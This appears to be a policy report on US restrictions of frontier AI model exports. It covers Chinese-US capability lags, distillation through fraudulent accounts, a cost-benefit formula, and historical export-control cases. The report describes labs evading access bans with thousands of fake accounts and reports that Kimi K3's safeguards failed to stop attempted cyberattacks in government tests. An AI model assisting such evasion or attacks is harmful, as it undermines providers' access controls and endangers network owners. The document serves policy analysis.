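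DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured lag depends on the test. It was five months on AISI's short tasks, more than seven in the simulated attack, and about eight across CAISI's five subject areas.

| Measured by | What was compared | Lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average | The average hides a range of 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Wide margins of error |
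| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | About 8 months | One model |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months | Outsiders can't repeat the unpublished tests |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months | Matches an older US model, not Mythos |
| AISI | Best open models, hacking | 4 to 7 months | No active defenders in the simulations |

All of these estimates concern models from before August 2026, and both countries' developers have released stronger ones since.

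### Looking back and looking forward

Nearly all the published lags measure how long ago an American model was as good as a Chinese one is today. An official who is about to withhold a model needs to know how long a rival will take to match it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by a commentator who writes as scaling01, explains the distinction and estimates both figures for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

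On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when Moonshot announced it in July. But if Chinese laboratories kept improving at their recent pace, Moonshot and Z.ai would not match Mythos Preview until late December, almost nine months after Anthropic announced it. The plausible range for the two companies was about seven to twelve months. This projected lag is longer than Kimi K3's because Mythos Preview was such a large jump. The forecast relies on Mythos Preview's score on the index, which is itself an estimate. The lag also depends on the index used. On a popular one that gives a lot of weight to short programming jobs, scaling01 found Kimi K3 less than two months behind.

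Direct hacking tests support the idea that Mythos-level models are harder to match than the backward figures imply. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with the strongest American models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The American models reached arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 reached it in none. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

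The lag can also grow. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the companies, that Z.ai has missed its November target for its next flagship. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

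An official withholding a Mythos-level model could therefore reasonably plan for a substitute to appear in six months to a year. For a model only slightly better than its rivals, it would be safer to assume four months or less.

### How a restriction leaks

A thief who copied a model's weights would end the delay at once. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign government stealing the weights of an American frontier model, although a successful theft would probably stay secret. Banning foreign customers does little to reduce this risk, because the weights remain on the developer's servers, and only better security there would help.

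Distillation is much better documented. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

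Other American developers have similar complaints. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reports. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

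A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The ministry is right that the technique is common. Anthropic distils its own models, and it objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms.

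It is harder to tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said that engineering, algorithms and data mattered too. Both views appear in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Researchers on one academic project used only about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to help train a Chinese one, so the number of exchanges is not a reliable measure of what a developer gains.

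Distillation doesn't replace computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A laboratory with so much less computing power can copy particular skills more easily than a whole model.

False identities and resellers make this possible. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so the three laboratories were already getting around a ban. Anthropic found one reseller's network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Across the three campaigns, accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which a legitimate heavy user could easily reach. A legal order to exclude Chinese users would have added penalties to a rule the company was already struggling to enforce.

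Looking for suspicious patterns seems to work better than asking users where they are from. The Business Times reports that American developers' safeguards against distillation contributed to Z.ai's delay. These safeguards let developers slow copying without cutting off honest foreign customers.

They are less useful against an individual attacker. A laboratory that wants to copy a model needs many answers from it, which somebody may notice, but a hacker may need only one account, or an American acquaintance willing to pass on the answers. A provider could block 99 per cent of distillation traffic and still fail to keep a determined spy from using the model.

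Washington can't do much about the demand for these accounts inside China, where Lawfare doubts it has enough leverage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control. It recommends combining limits on training computation, limits on what users can ask a model and how often, and identity checks for cloud customers. This is sensible, but allied governments would have to apply the same rules, and they will be less willing if Washington also cuts off their hospitals and banks.

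### What withholding costs

The most obvious cost is lost foreign sales, which equal what foreigners would have spent on the restricted model minus what they spend on the developer's other models instead. Outsiders can't measure this loss, and no frontier developer seems to publish it. In June, customers could use Opus 4.8 instead, so Anthropic probably lost much less revenue than Fable 5's foreign sales would have brought in.

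The figures for research staff are better. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo showing that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. They say up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals shuts most of the laboratories' engineers out of their own best models.

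That conclusion is too strong. Many foreign-born engineers are now US citizens or lawful permanent residents, and the deemed-export rule doesn't treat either group as foreign. "Up to 70 per cent" is also the top of a range. But the work would suffer even if only a quarter of a research team lost access, and some of those people could take their skills to a laboratory in London or Beijing.

Any loss to defenders has not been measured. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, quotes a security researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings and called the order an "own goal" for national defence.

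Competitors tried to win over Anthropic's customers. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model any business could download and run without worrying about borders. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

Graylin and Rosenwasser say that all three announcements were responses to the order. The advertising may have been a response, but Z.ai can't have trained a frontier-class model in the few days after Lutnick's letter. The big rise in Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic also began long before June, so it isn't evidence of the order's effect. Better evidence would be a list of customers who cancelled contracts and gave the order as their reason.

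### A worked illustration

Suppose Washington is considering how long to withhold a model. The dollar figures here are invented, and only the arithmetic is meant seriously.

Net gain = b × min(T, L) − c × T

T is the number of months for which Washington withholds the model, and L is the number of months until the target has a substitute. Each month of real denial brings a benefit b, such as attacks prevented, and each month of restriction does harm c. The benefit lasts min(T, L) months, the smaller of the two, because it stops when the substitute arrives.

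Let b be $800 million and c be $500 million. If L is four months, withholding the model for two months gives

800 × 2 − 500 × 2 = $600 million,

or +$0.6 billion. Four months gives +$1.2 billion, which is the best possible result. After that Washington loses $500 million a month for nothing. The gain is gone after 6.4 months, and after 12 months the result is −$2.8 billion.

| Time withheld | Substitute already exists (L = 0) | L = 4 months | L = 8 months |
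|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | −$0.3 billion | +$0.2 billion | +$0.2 billion |
| 2 months | −$1.0 billion | +$0.6 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| 4 months | −$2.0 billion | +$1.2 billion | +$1.2 billion |
| 12 months | −$6.0 billion | −$2.8 billion | +$0.4 billion |

With these values, a year-long restriction is worthwhile only if the substitute takes more than seven and a half months to appear. The published estimates include both shorter and longer times, so even an official who knew b and c exactly couldn't be confident that the restriction was worthwhile.

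Leakage reduces b. If attackers use resellers and half the benefit disappears, b falls to $400 million, which is less than c, and the restriction loses money from the first day. With these figures, that happens whenever leakage removes more than 37.5 per cent of the benefit.

The formula also leaves out any costs after the model returns. Suppose some customers never come back, at a cost of $100 million a month. The four-month restriction's $1.2 billion gain would be gone a year after the model's return. After 20 months, the net loss would be $0.8 billion and still growing. A sudden shutdown may also frighten customers away, however short it is. In that case even an 18-day restriction could end in a net loss, since its gain of about $0.2 billion would cover less than two months of those losses.

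Officials fully control only one of the four terms, T. They can estimate L but learn its true value only when the substitute arrives. A developer could work out its own part of c from its sales records, but nobody can put a reliable value on the flaws that defenders didn't find or the researcher who decided not to move to California. The value of denial, b, is the hardest to estimate because it depends on attacks that never took place. A hostile service that was already good at hacking might have gained almost nothing from the model, or might have used it to shut down a payment system.

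The formula is still useful despite this uncertainty. An official who proposes a 12-month restriction can be asked what L would have to be for the restriction to be worthwhile, and then has to justify that number in light of the test results.

### Is delay worth buying?

Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that withholding a model achieves its aim. They accept that a Mythos-level model could give a hostile user real advantages if its safeguards failed, but they think chip controls show that denying access doesn't work for long, because three years of tightening restrictions did not open a durable gap. They suspect that the controls made things worse by pushing Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away.

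AISI's figures are consistent with a narrowing gap. But nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, and the delays at Z.ai suggest that restrictions can still slow Chinese developers. Anthropic also argues that people wrongly take distilled models as proof that chip controls have failed. Anthropic has supported those controls, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its argument is sound on this point, because a laboratory that catches up by copying American models hasn't shown that it could have done so alone.

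The R Street Institute raises the more practical objection that export controls need physical chokepoints, such as serial numbers officials can track and warehouses they can inspect, and a hosted model has neither. Users can disguise their location or pass the model's answers to someone else.

This is a strong argument against sorting the general public by nationality, but a weaker one against controlling hosted models at all, because the provider can cut off access from its own servers. Anthropic switched off both models within hours in June, which nobody could have done with a shipment of chips. The main difficulty is cutting off the right people, though Anthropic can check a few thousand security professionals far more carefully than hundreds of millions of ordinary users.

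The best argument for delay holds even if the restriction is short-lived. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders who already have the strongest closed models to prepare. If a defender fixes a flaw in the third month, it stays fixed when the substitute arrives in the fourth. Some of the benefit therefore continues after L, so b × min(T, L) may understate the value of a short delay.

The need for that time is real. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts at "The Last Ones". UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in their tests. Moonshot published the model's weights in July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The price won't deter attackers. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack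 costs about $85 with the closed Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Whether four months is long enough depends on what needs repairing. A browser company can send a fix to most of its users within days, but a hospital with old equipment may need a year, and replacing encryption is also slow. Delay therefore helps most with software that updates quickly, provided someone uses the time to look for flaws.

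The June order failed to meet that condition for two weeks because it took Mythos 5 away from defenders as well. The argument for buying time therefore supports tiered access, in which vetted defenders get the strongest model early, including foreign defenders who run the same software. It doesn't support withdrawing a model from allies altogether, since keeping Mythos from engineers at a French power company doesn't make the company's unpatched systems any safer.

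Project Glasswing's partners probably already have data that could settle part of the disagreement between critics and supporters of delay. If they reported how many serious flaws they found with Mythos, and how many of those they repaired before an open model could find them, officials would have their first real estimate of b.

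## What earlier export controls show

The United States has withheld valuable technology from foreign buyers before, and some of those disputes are over. It dropped most of its limits on encryption exports between 1996 and 2000. It put commercial satellites under arms-export rules in 1999 and took 15 years to release most of them. It never exported the F-22 fighter. These cases show what made a restriction hard to keep, though three cases with different outcomes are not enough to estimate the odds for frontier models.

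### Encryption: the limit that gave way

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The State Department treated encryption as a munition and, with some exceptions, refused general exports of products with keys longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and attributed it to political compromise.

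The limit aged quickly. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Months later a student at MIT needed the same time on one $83,000 machine. By January 1997 the time was down to 3.5 hours, according to Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a history by Congress's research staff. On the equipment used in that last attack, a 56-bit key would have taken

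3.5 × 2¹⁶ = 229,376 hours,

or about 26 years.

The National Security Agency and the Justice Department wanted the limits because they needed to read intercepted messages. Intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they expected to lose much of this ability in the long run, so the controls were meant to buy time. Licensing also let the government examine products before they went abroad. The Clinton administration then went further and tried to use licensing to promote "key recovery", which gives a third party a spare key that the police can obtain. Companies could export strong encryption more easily if they built key recovery into their products.

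Americans could legally use any encryption, but the export limit also weakened the products they used. Netscape put a 40-bit version of its browser online, where foreigners could download it, and sold a stronger version in a box. Far more Americans used the weak version because downloading it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with 40-bit encryption everywhere. A second version was fairly cheap to write but not to market and support.

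Officials generally made exceptions for banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, letting them have stronger products, much as Commerce let approved institutions use Mythos 5 in June. Many of these exceptions were unwritten, and sellers often couldn't find out in advance whether a foreign customer qualified.

The opposition was unusually broad. Software companies feared losing sales, multinationals wanted to use the same systems with their foreign clients, and privacy groups distrusted key recovery. In 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and the National Rifle Association, formed a joint lobby. A House bill to loosen the controls had more than 250 co-sponsors, a majority of the chamber, but never reached a vote.

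Opponents also pointed to foreign substitutes. A George Washington University study in June 1999 found more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. Only about 167 were confirmed to be strong, and the National Research Council had earlier found serious faults in several foreign products. One British program accepted a single-character key. Few foreign products came built into software that people already used. The council concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption among ordinary users but could not stop major powers, which were among the most important targets, from using their own practically unbreakable ciphers.

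Foreign substitutes for American encryption kept improving. In March 1998 an American company, Network Associates, announced that a Swiss company had written its own version of PGP, a 128-bit encryption program that Network Associates could not export. The Swiss programmers worked from a printed book, which anyone could export. In its 2000 report on the controls, the U.S. Department of Commerce said that only a small number of countries could make highly sophisticated encryption, but a year later it said the number was growing.

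### What the Bernstein case settled

Daniel Bernstein, a professor at the University of Illinois, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, but the government said he needed an export licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and in May 1999 an appeals court upheld his challenge by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher wrote for the majority that the rules made scientists seek permission before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

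The court withdrew the ruling in September, less than five months after issuing it, to rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the judges sent the case back to the lower court, where it continued until 2003, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Other judges had reached different conclusions. One upheld a ban on exporting code on a diskette, although the same code could be freely exported in a book, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In April 2000 another appeals court agreed with Bernstein that source code was protected speech, but did not decide whether national security could justify the controls.

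The lawsuits made the controls riskier to defend but never forced the government to drop them. Legion LegalTech's suit over Fable 5 also ended before a judge ruled, after officials changed course. Bernstein's argument would probably help a developer who wants to publish weights more than a customer who wants access to a hosted model, since the customer isn't publishing anything.

The government retreated in stages:

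- **Late 1996:** President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department to Commerce. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add key recovery within two years.
- **1998:** The administration dropped that promise for 56-bit products and allowed stronger ones for more industries, including insurance and health care.
- **January 2000:** Companies could export retail products of any key length without a licence, after a technical review, except to seven countries that Washington listed as sponsors of terrorism. Sales of other products to foreign governments still needed a licence.
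- **October 2000:** Commerce removed most of the remaining distinction between government and private buyers in the European Union and eight other countries.

Officials stopped withholding strong encryption from most foreigners, but they kept the technical review and many of the reporting requirements.

### Satellites: fifteen years under the wrong rules

In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial satellites from munitions controls to the Commerce Department. Investigators later alleged that two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, had helped China work out why its rockets carrying their satellites had failed. The same knowledge could have improved Chinese missiles. Schinasi (1998) told a Senate committee in *Export Controls* that by September 1998 the allegation had drawn Congress's attention to the licensing change.

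Congress returned satellites to the munitions list that year and took away the president's power to remove them. The transfer took effect on 15 March 1999, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). Hoffner (2020) notes in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that the companies' violations mainly concerned the rockets, which the Commerce Department's satellite licences had not covered.

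Manufacturers complained that the rules were driving buyers to Europe. The French company Alcatel advertised satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained no parts subject to the US arms-export regulations. The American share of the market did fall, though estimates differ widely:

- Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) gives a trade association's figure of a drop from 75 to 45 per cent in under two years.
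- The Space Review has a fall from an average of 83 per cent before 1999 to 50 per cent.
- An article in Breaking Defense calling for reform cites a fall in the US share of space commerce from about 70 per cent to less than 30 by 2008.
- Hoffner reports 63 per cent in 1996–98 and 41 per cent in 2002–05, but 69 per cent in 2013, when the controls were still in force.

The recovery is hard to explain if the controls caused the whole decline. Hoffner adds that the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the order. If the figure from 2000 used that method, it mostly counted satellites that customers had ordered before the stricter rules began. The dot-com crash also bankrupted several American space companies, and Europe had its own reasons to build satellites. Even the best-selling "ITAR-free" model turned out to contain American parts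 that suppliers had shipped without the right licences. Via Satellite (2000) acknowledged that it might be impossible to say how much of the decline the controls caused.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a survey of 202 companies and business units, gives a better idea of how export controls did harm. The State Department had refused less than 1 per cent of the companies' licence applications, yet they reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, mainly because licences took so long. The companies wanted looser rules, so they may have exaggerated. But it is plausible that delays lost them sales, since a buyer with a launch date may choose another supplier rather than wait for a licence decision.

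By 2012 the Departments of Defense and State, which ran the controls, agreed with much of the criticism. Their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that munitions controls on commonly available satellites brought "no noticeable benefit to national security". Buyers could get similar technology elsewhere, and when they did, the US government learned less about what they were building.

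Congress gave the president back his authority in the defence act for 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce's list in November 2014. Military satellites and the most capable imaging satellites stayed on the munitions list, and the ban on sales to China remained. Hoffner thinks keeping the ban made the reform politically possible. Open sale resumed only for allies and for ordinary products.

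Reclassifying satellites took so long partly because Congress had written their classification into law. Officials could loosen the encryption rules four times in four years, but they couldn't reclassify satellites without a new act. A statute on frontier models would be safer if it set the procedure and let officials decide, and revise, which models it covers.

### The F-22, and the F-35 beside it

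The F-22 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin built for the US Air Force. From 1998, Congress's annual defence spending acts barred the government from using the money to approve an F-22 sale to any foreign government. Japan, Australia and Israel, all close partners, were interested in buying it.

Supporters of selling the F-22 to Japan had strong arguments. The Congressional Research Service's *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (2009) explains that exports would have kept the production line open and strengthened an ally that hosted about 53,000 American troops. Lockheed estimated that the programme supported some 25,000 direct jobs in 44 states. Opponents feared an arms race in East Asia and leaks of the technology. Japanese military personnel had leaked secret data on another American weapon system in 2002. The House tried to repeal the ban in its spending bill for 2007, but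 opponents of a sale restored it in negotiations with the Senate.

Even David Obey, the congressman behind the ban on F-22 exports, acknowledged in 2006 that "times may have changed", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raptor Roulette*. But repealing the ban would not have been enough to make the plane ready for export. General Norton Schwartz, who then led the Air Force, said in the magazine's *On F-22s for Japan* that the F-22 was not designed for export and that making a version fit to release would be expensive. Production ended after 195 aircraft. Japan chose the F-35 in December 2011 (Congressional Research Service, 2013).

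Lockheed also makes the F-35, which the US government planned as a multinational aircraft from the start. Seven allies share the development costs, and 19 governments have agreed to buy it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024). Lockheed had delivered 1,230 of the jets by September 2025, The Jerusalem Post reports.

Buyers of the F-35 have to meet conditions. Washington removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in July 2019 because it had bought a Russian air-defence system, the S-400, which might have helped Russia study the jet's stealth. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026), the ban on transfers to Turkey can legally be lifted only if Turkey no longer has the S-400, promises not to get it back, and has not bought other Russian equipment that endangers the F-35's secrets. President Trump said in July 2026 that he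 would consider a sale. In August the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said the sale was "at a standstill" because Turkey still had the S-400s, according to Semafor's *‘At a standstill’*.

The F-22 and the F-35 are the most useful comparison because they have the same manufacturer, the same government and many of the same would-be customers. Allies could buy the F-35, which was designed with export in mind and whose buyers had accepted conditions. This also made the F-22 ban easier to keep, since Washington could refuse Japan the F-22 and still sell it the F-35.

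### Where frontier models fit

| | Encryption | Commercial satellites | F-22 | Frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign substitutes | Many, of uneven quality | Comparable ones from Europe | No equal, but other fighters were on sale | Some months behind |
| Users | Businesses and individuals everywhere | Satellite operators | One air force | The public for Fable, vetted organisations for Mythos |
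| Pressure to sell | Broad coalition | Manufacturers, later joined by the Pentagon | Lockheed, some Air Force leaders and allies | Developers, their customers and security specialists |
| Could secrecy last? | No, the methods were public | Only for the most advanced parts | Largely | For weights perhaps, for abilities not long |
| Outcome | Sale with inspection | Sale to allies, with exceptions | No foreign sales | Unsettled |

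**Substitutes.** A new frontier model may have no foreign equal, like the F-22. Within about a year, at present lags, foreign customers can probably get something similar, and the case for withholding the model starts to weaken, as the case for limiting exported encryption to 40-bit keys did. Pressure to release any one model should therefore grow quickly. But if Washington restricted each new model in turn, foreign customers could still always be a version behind.

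The Pentagon paid about $32 billion to develop the F-22 and was its only customer, so the project could survive without exports. Investors fund frontier models and expect foreign revenue. Fable has customers all over the world, which makes it much more like encryption software. A Mythos that a few dozen organisations use to test power grids is more like the F-22, and would be even more so if the government became its main buyer.

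Strong industry lobbying isn't always enough to loosen export controls. The F-22 supported jobs in 44 states, and its supporters still lost. Lobbying seems to work best when companies have nothing else to sell. Encryption limits affected a software company's whole product range, while Lockheed could offer foreign air forces the F-35. If Anthropic loses only Mythos's foreign customers, it is in Lockheed's position, with other models to offer them. Losing Fable's foreign customers would put it in the software companies' position.

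Model weights are harder to keep secret than the F-22's technology but easier than encryption. Much of the skill needed to build the F-22 was in its workforce, and only the US Air Force flew it, while the mathematics of encryption could cross a border in a book. An AI developer can guard the file containing a model's weights but can't rule out distillation or independent discovery.

### Where the comparison breaks

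Encryption software could spread from a single copy, as the National Research Council pointed out, and nobody could take it back. The same is true of model weights. Of the earlier products, the F-35 comes closest to staying under American control after sale. A Pentagon office oversees the support that keeps foreign-owned F-35s flying, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. An owner that fell out with Washington could therefore eventually have trouble maintaining them. Hosted models can be cut off faster. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two within hours.

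Officials can reverse the sale of a hosted model if a customer turns out to be a front for a foreign intelligence service, which makes it less risky to allow the sale. This may be one reason Fable 5's customers waited 18 days while the satellite industry waited 15 years. But it also makes a reopening less secure. A later president could have restored the encryption limits but could not have removed the strong products already on foreign computers, whereas an official can cut off a hosted model's existing customers.

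Some satellite customers apparently bought elsewhere because American export controls meant delay and paperwork, even though refusals were rare. A hospital that could lose an AI model it already uses has a stronger reason to avoid American suppliers. But American satellite manufacturers won back their market share while the controls were still in place, even though rivals advertised "ITAR-free" satellites. That is a reason not to read too much into Sakana's promise of frontier capability without export-control risk until customers actually switch.

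Selling two versions is also easier now. Netscape had to distribute and support separate programs, while Anthropic can run the same model with different safeguards, so Americans need not get a weaker version just because foreigners do. Weaker versions abroad still harm defenders, though. Weak exported encryption made American companies' messages to their foreign partners easier to intercept, and allies' unpatched systems carry a similar risk today.

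All of this depends on the weights staying with the provider. If an American consortium installs a model in a foreign ministry's own data centre and hands over the weights, the US government faces the same problem it had with encryption, and has to decide before the sale whether it can accept never getting the model back.

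## What to do under each assumption about the US stance

An allied government has to decide how far to rely on American models before it knows which ones Washington will let it keep using. Washington can treat models differently, as it does with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and it can change its decision in an afternoon, as it did on 12 June. Outsiders can watch for the signs below without secret information.

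| Stance | Signs that it is in force | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open export | Foreigners can buy new models when Americans can, with the same abilities | Fable 5.2 |
| Tiered access | Identity checks, approved lists, versions with different safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
| Access as leverage | Officials mention access alongside trade, minerals or regulation; similar allies get different terms | Allies signed supply-chain pacts while Washington restricted their access, but a direct exchange is unconfirmed |
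| Withdrawal | Even close allies lose the strongest models, with no end date | Fable 5, for 18 days in June |

Washington's treatment of Britain is a particularly useful sign of how it might treat other allies. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. By October it had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If the administration made a similar request again, other allies could hardly expect better treatment.

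### Open export: buy good models and put them to work

Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers, countries with substantial economies but no frontier developer, should import American models. Without them, companies may lose customers to rivals with better AI, ministries may struggle with a flood of AI-written filings and legal challenges, and defenders may face attackers with stronger tools. No country besides the United States and China has enough capital, energy, chips and talent to compete at the frontier, and the leaders' computing power keeps growing.

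He is also wary of national champions. A government that funds a weaker domestic model has a political reason to push its agencies and companies into using it. Such a project can also fail slowly, because ministers can always wait another year for results rather than admit they wasted the money.

An ally that needs good AI does not necessarily need the best. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* separates uses that need frontier models from those for which "good enough" AI will do. A town hall translating letters can use the second kind, which can be much cheaper. According to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*, the Chinese open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens in May 2026, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. An ally should sort its uses this way before it negotiates, and pay for frontier access only for the uses that need it.

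The remaining money can go toward adoption, which covers training staff, cleaning up records and redesigning services. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think adoption is where middle powers can compete and even lead.

Leicht considers ordinary subscriptions too flimsy for a strategic import, because developers keep changing their prices and products. He wants governments to sign long-term framework agreements with developers. These would cover the government's own use and set guarantees for the contracts that private companies sign. He distinguishes three risks:

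- **Rising prices or worse service:** Competition is the remedy. Data-centre deals should not tie a country to one developer, and important software should work with several models.
- **Rationed supply:** Every answer uses computing power, so a provider short of chips may favour its home market or its own training runs. Nobody can stockpile answers. A country can spread its demand across providers and locations, and build some capacity at home.
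- **A complete cut-off:** No contract removes this risk. Leicht suggests secure domestic data centres for national-security work, and a somewhat weaker model from a dependable ally as a fallback.

He called a cut-off a "nuclear option" that would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. Washington imposed a limited one within months. Anthropic's business survived, probably because the order didn't last long and left its older models on sale. The episode also showed a limit of access agreements, since a developer can promise notice of its own changes, or a refund, but can't promise to maintain access if the Commerce Department orders it cut off.

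If exports stay open, Washington mainly has to decide where to direct its help. Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which Leicht wrote with Sam Winter-Levy, Liam Patell and Sarosh Nagar, proposes focusing on treaty allies and important undecided countries in the Global South. It recommends that officials help exporters form consortia, use diplomacy to find demand and settle worries about sovereignty, and finance projects where capital is scarce. Germany can pay for its own AI, so financing is more useful in poorer countries, while diplomacy matters more with allies. Allied companies can also supply layers of an export package, as NYU DRI's *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons* notes.

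A company that depends on an American model should prepare to switch while its access is still stable. Its applications can send requests to a small routing program that picks the model, instead of calling one model directly. It should keep prompts, records and test cases in its own storage. Every few months, staff can run the same tests on a second model and note what fails. Companies that skip these tests tend to discover the second model's errors only during an outage.

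### Tiered access: qualify before the next release

Under tiered access, Washington should publish what an organisation has to do to move up a tier, and let trusted allies test models alongside its own agencies. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* recommends working through the G7 and the international network of AI safety institutes, and including the leading models in their reviews. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Washington to have an option between inaction and a shutdown. Tiers can provide one, because officials can ask a developer to tighten one group's permissions while everyone else keeps using the models.

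An allied government can list the power companies, banks and hospitals that most need the strongest defensive tools. It can vet their security staff itself and ask Washington and the developers to accept the results. This costs little, and it means an American company doesn't have to judge whether, for example, a Polish grid operator is genuine.

A more ambitious request is to host a model's weights on allied soil under American security rules. The Diffusion Rule's exception for friendly countries is a precedent. The value of such a deal depends on who controls the copy:

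| Arrangement | What the ally gains | What remains a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The American developer runs the copy in the ally's country | Sensitive requests stay in the country | The developer can still switch it off on Washington's orders |
| The ally runs the copy under US-approved guards, logs and staff checks, but the developer holds the decryption keys | More control over daily use | The ally can't restart the model without the developer |
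| The ally holds both the weights and the keys | The model keeps running through a dispute | Washington can never be sure of getting it back |

The agreement should list the grounds for suspension and specify who can order one. Washington would probably accept a stored copy only for older models or a few military users. Even then, an open-weight model would probably match that copy within about a year. A stored copy can help a country through a crisis, but it won't keep the country at the frontier.

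A company should seek special access only for the staff who need it, usually its security team, and check whether the permission covers contractors. If its other work runs on the general model, a problem with its vetted status won't stop customer service.

### Access as leverage: bargain early

Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the White House was judging allies partly by how they could help America win the AI race. The EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals, but the US was still restricting their access to frontier models. An EU delegation was in the United States to plan a technology dialogue. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that the bloc's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", which suggests that the EU expected the US to ask for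 changes to EU law.

If Washington wants concessions, it has to reliably grant access to allies that make them. That is difficult while American officials disagree about how to deal with partners on AI. GPPi describes diverging views between and within Commerce, State and the White House science office. Requests related to the danger, such as better security at data centres or action against chip smuggling, are also easier for an ally to accept than demands about farm tariffs. Meeting such requests makes the United States safer even if the wider relationship worsens.

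Allies have things to bargain with, and guywj's *The Future's Not Set* summarises an Economist article by Judith Dada that proposed pooling them. The Netherlands has ASML, whose lithography machines print the circuits on advanced chips. South Korea makes the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, Japan makes chip-making equipment, and Canada and Norway have energy. Germany could offer industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise. A group could withstand more pressure than one country acting alone, which is easy to punish.

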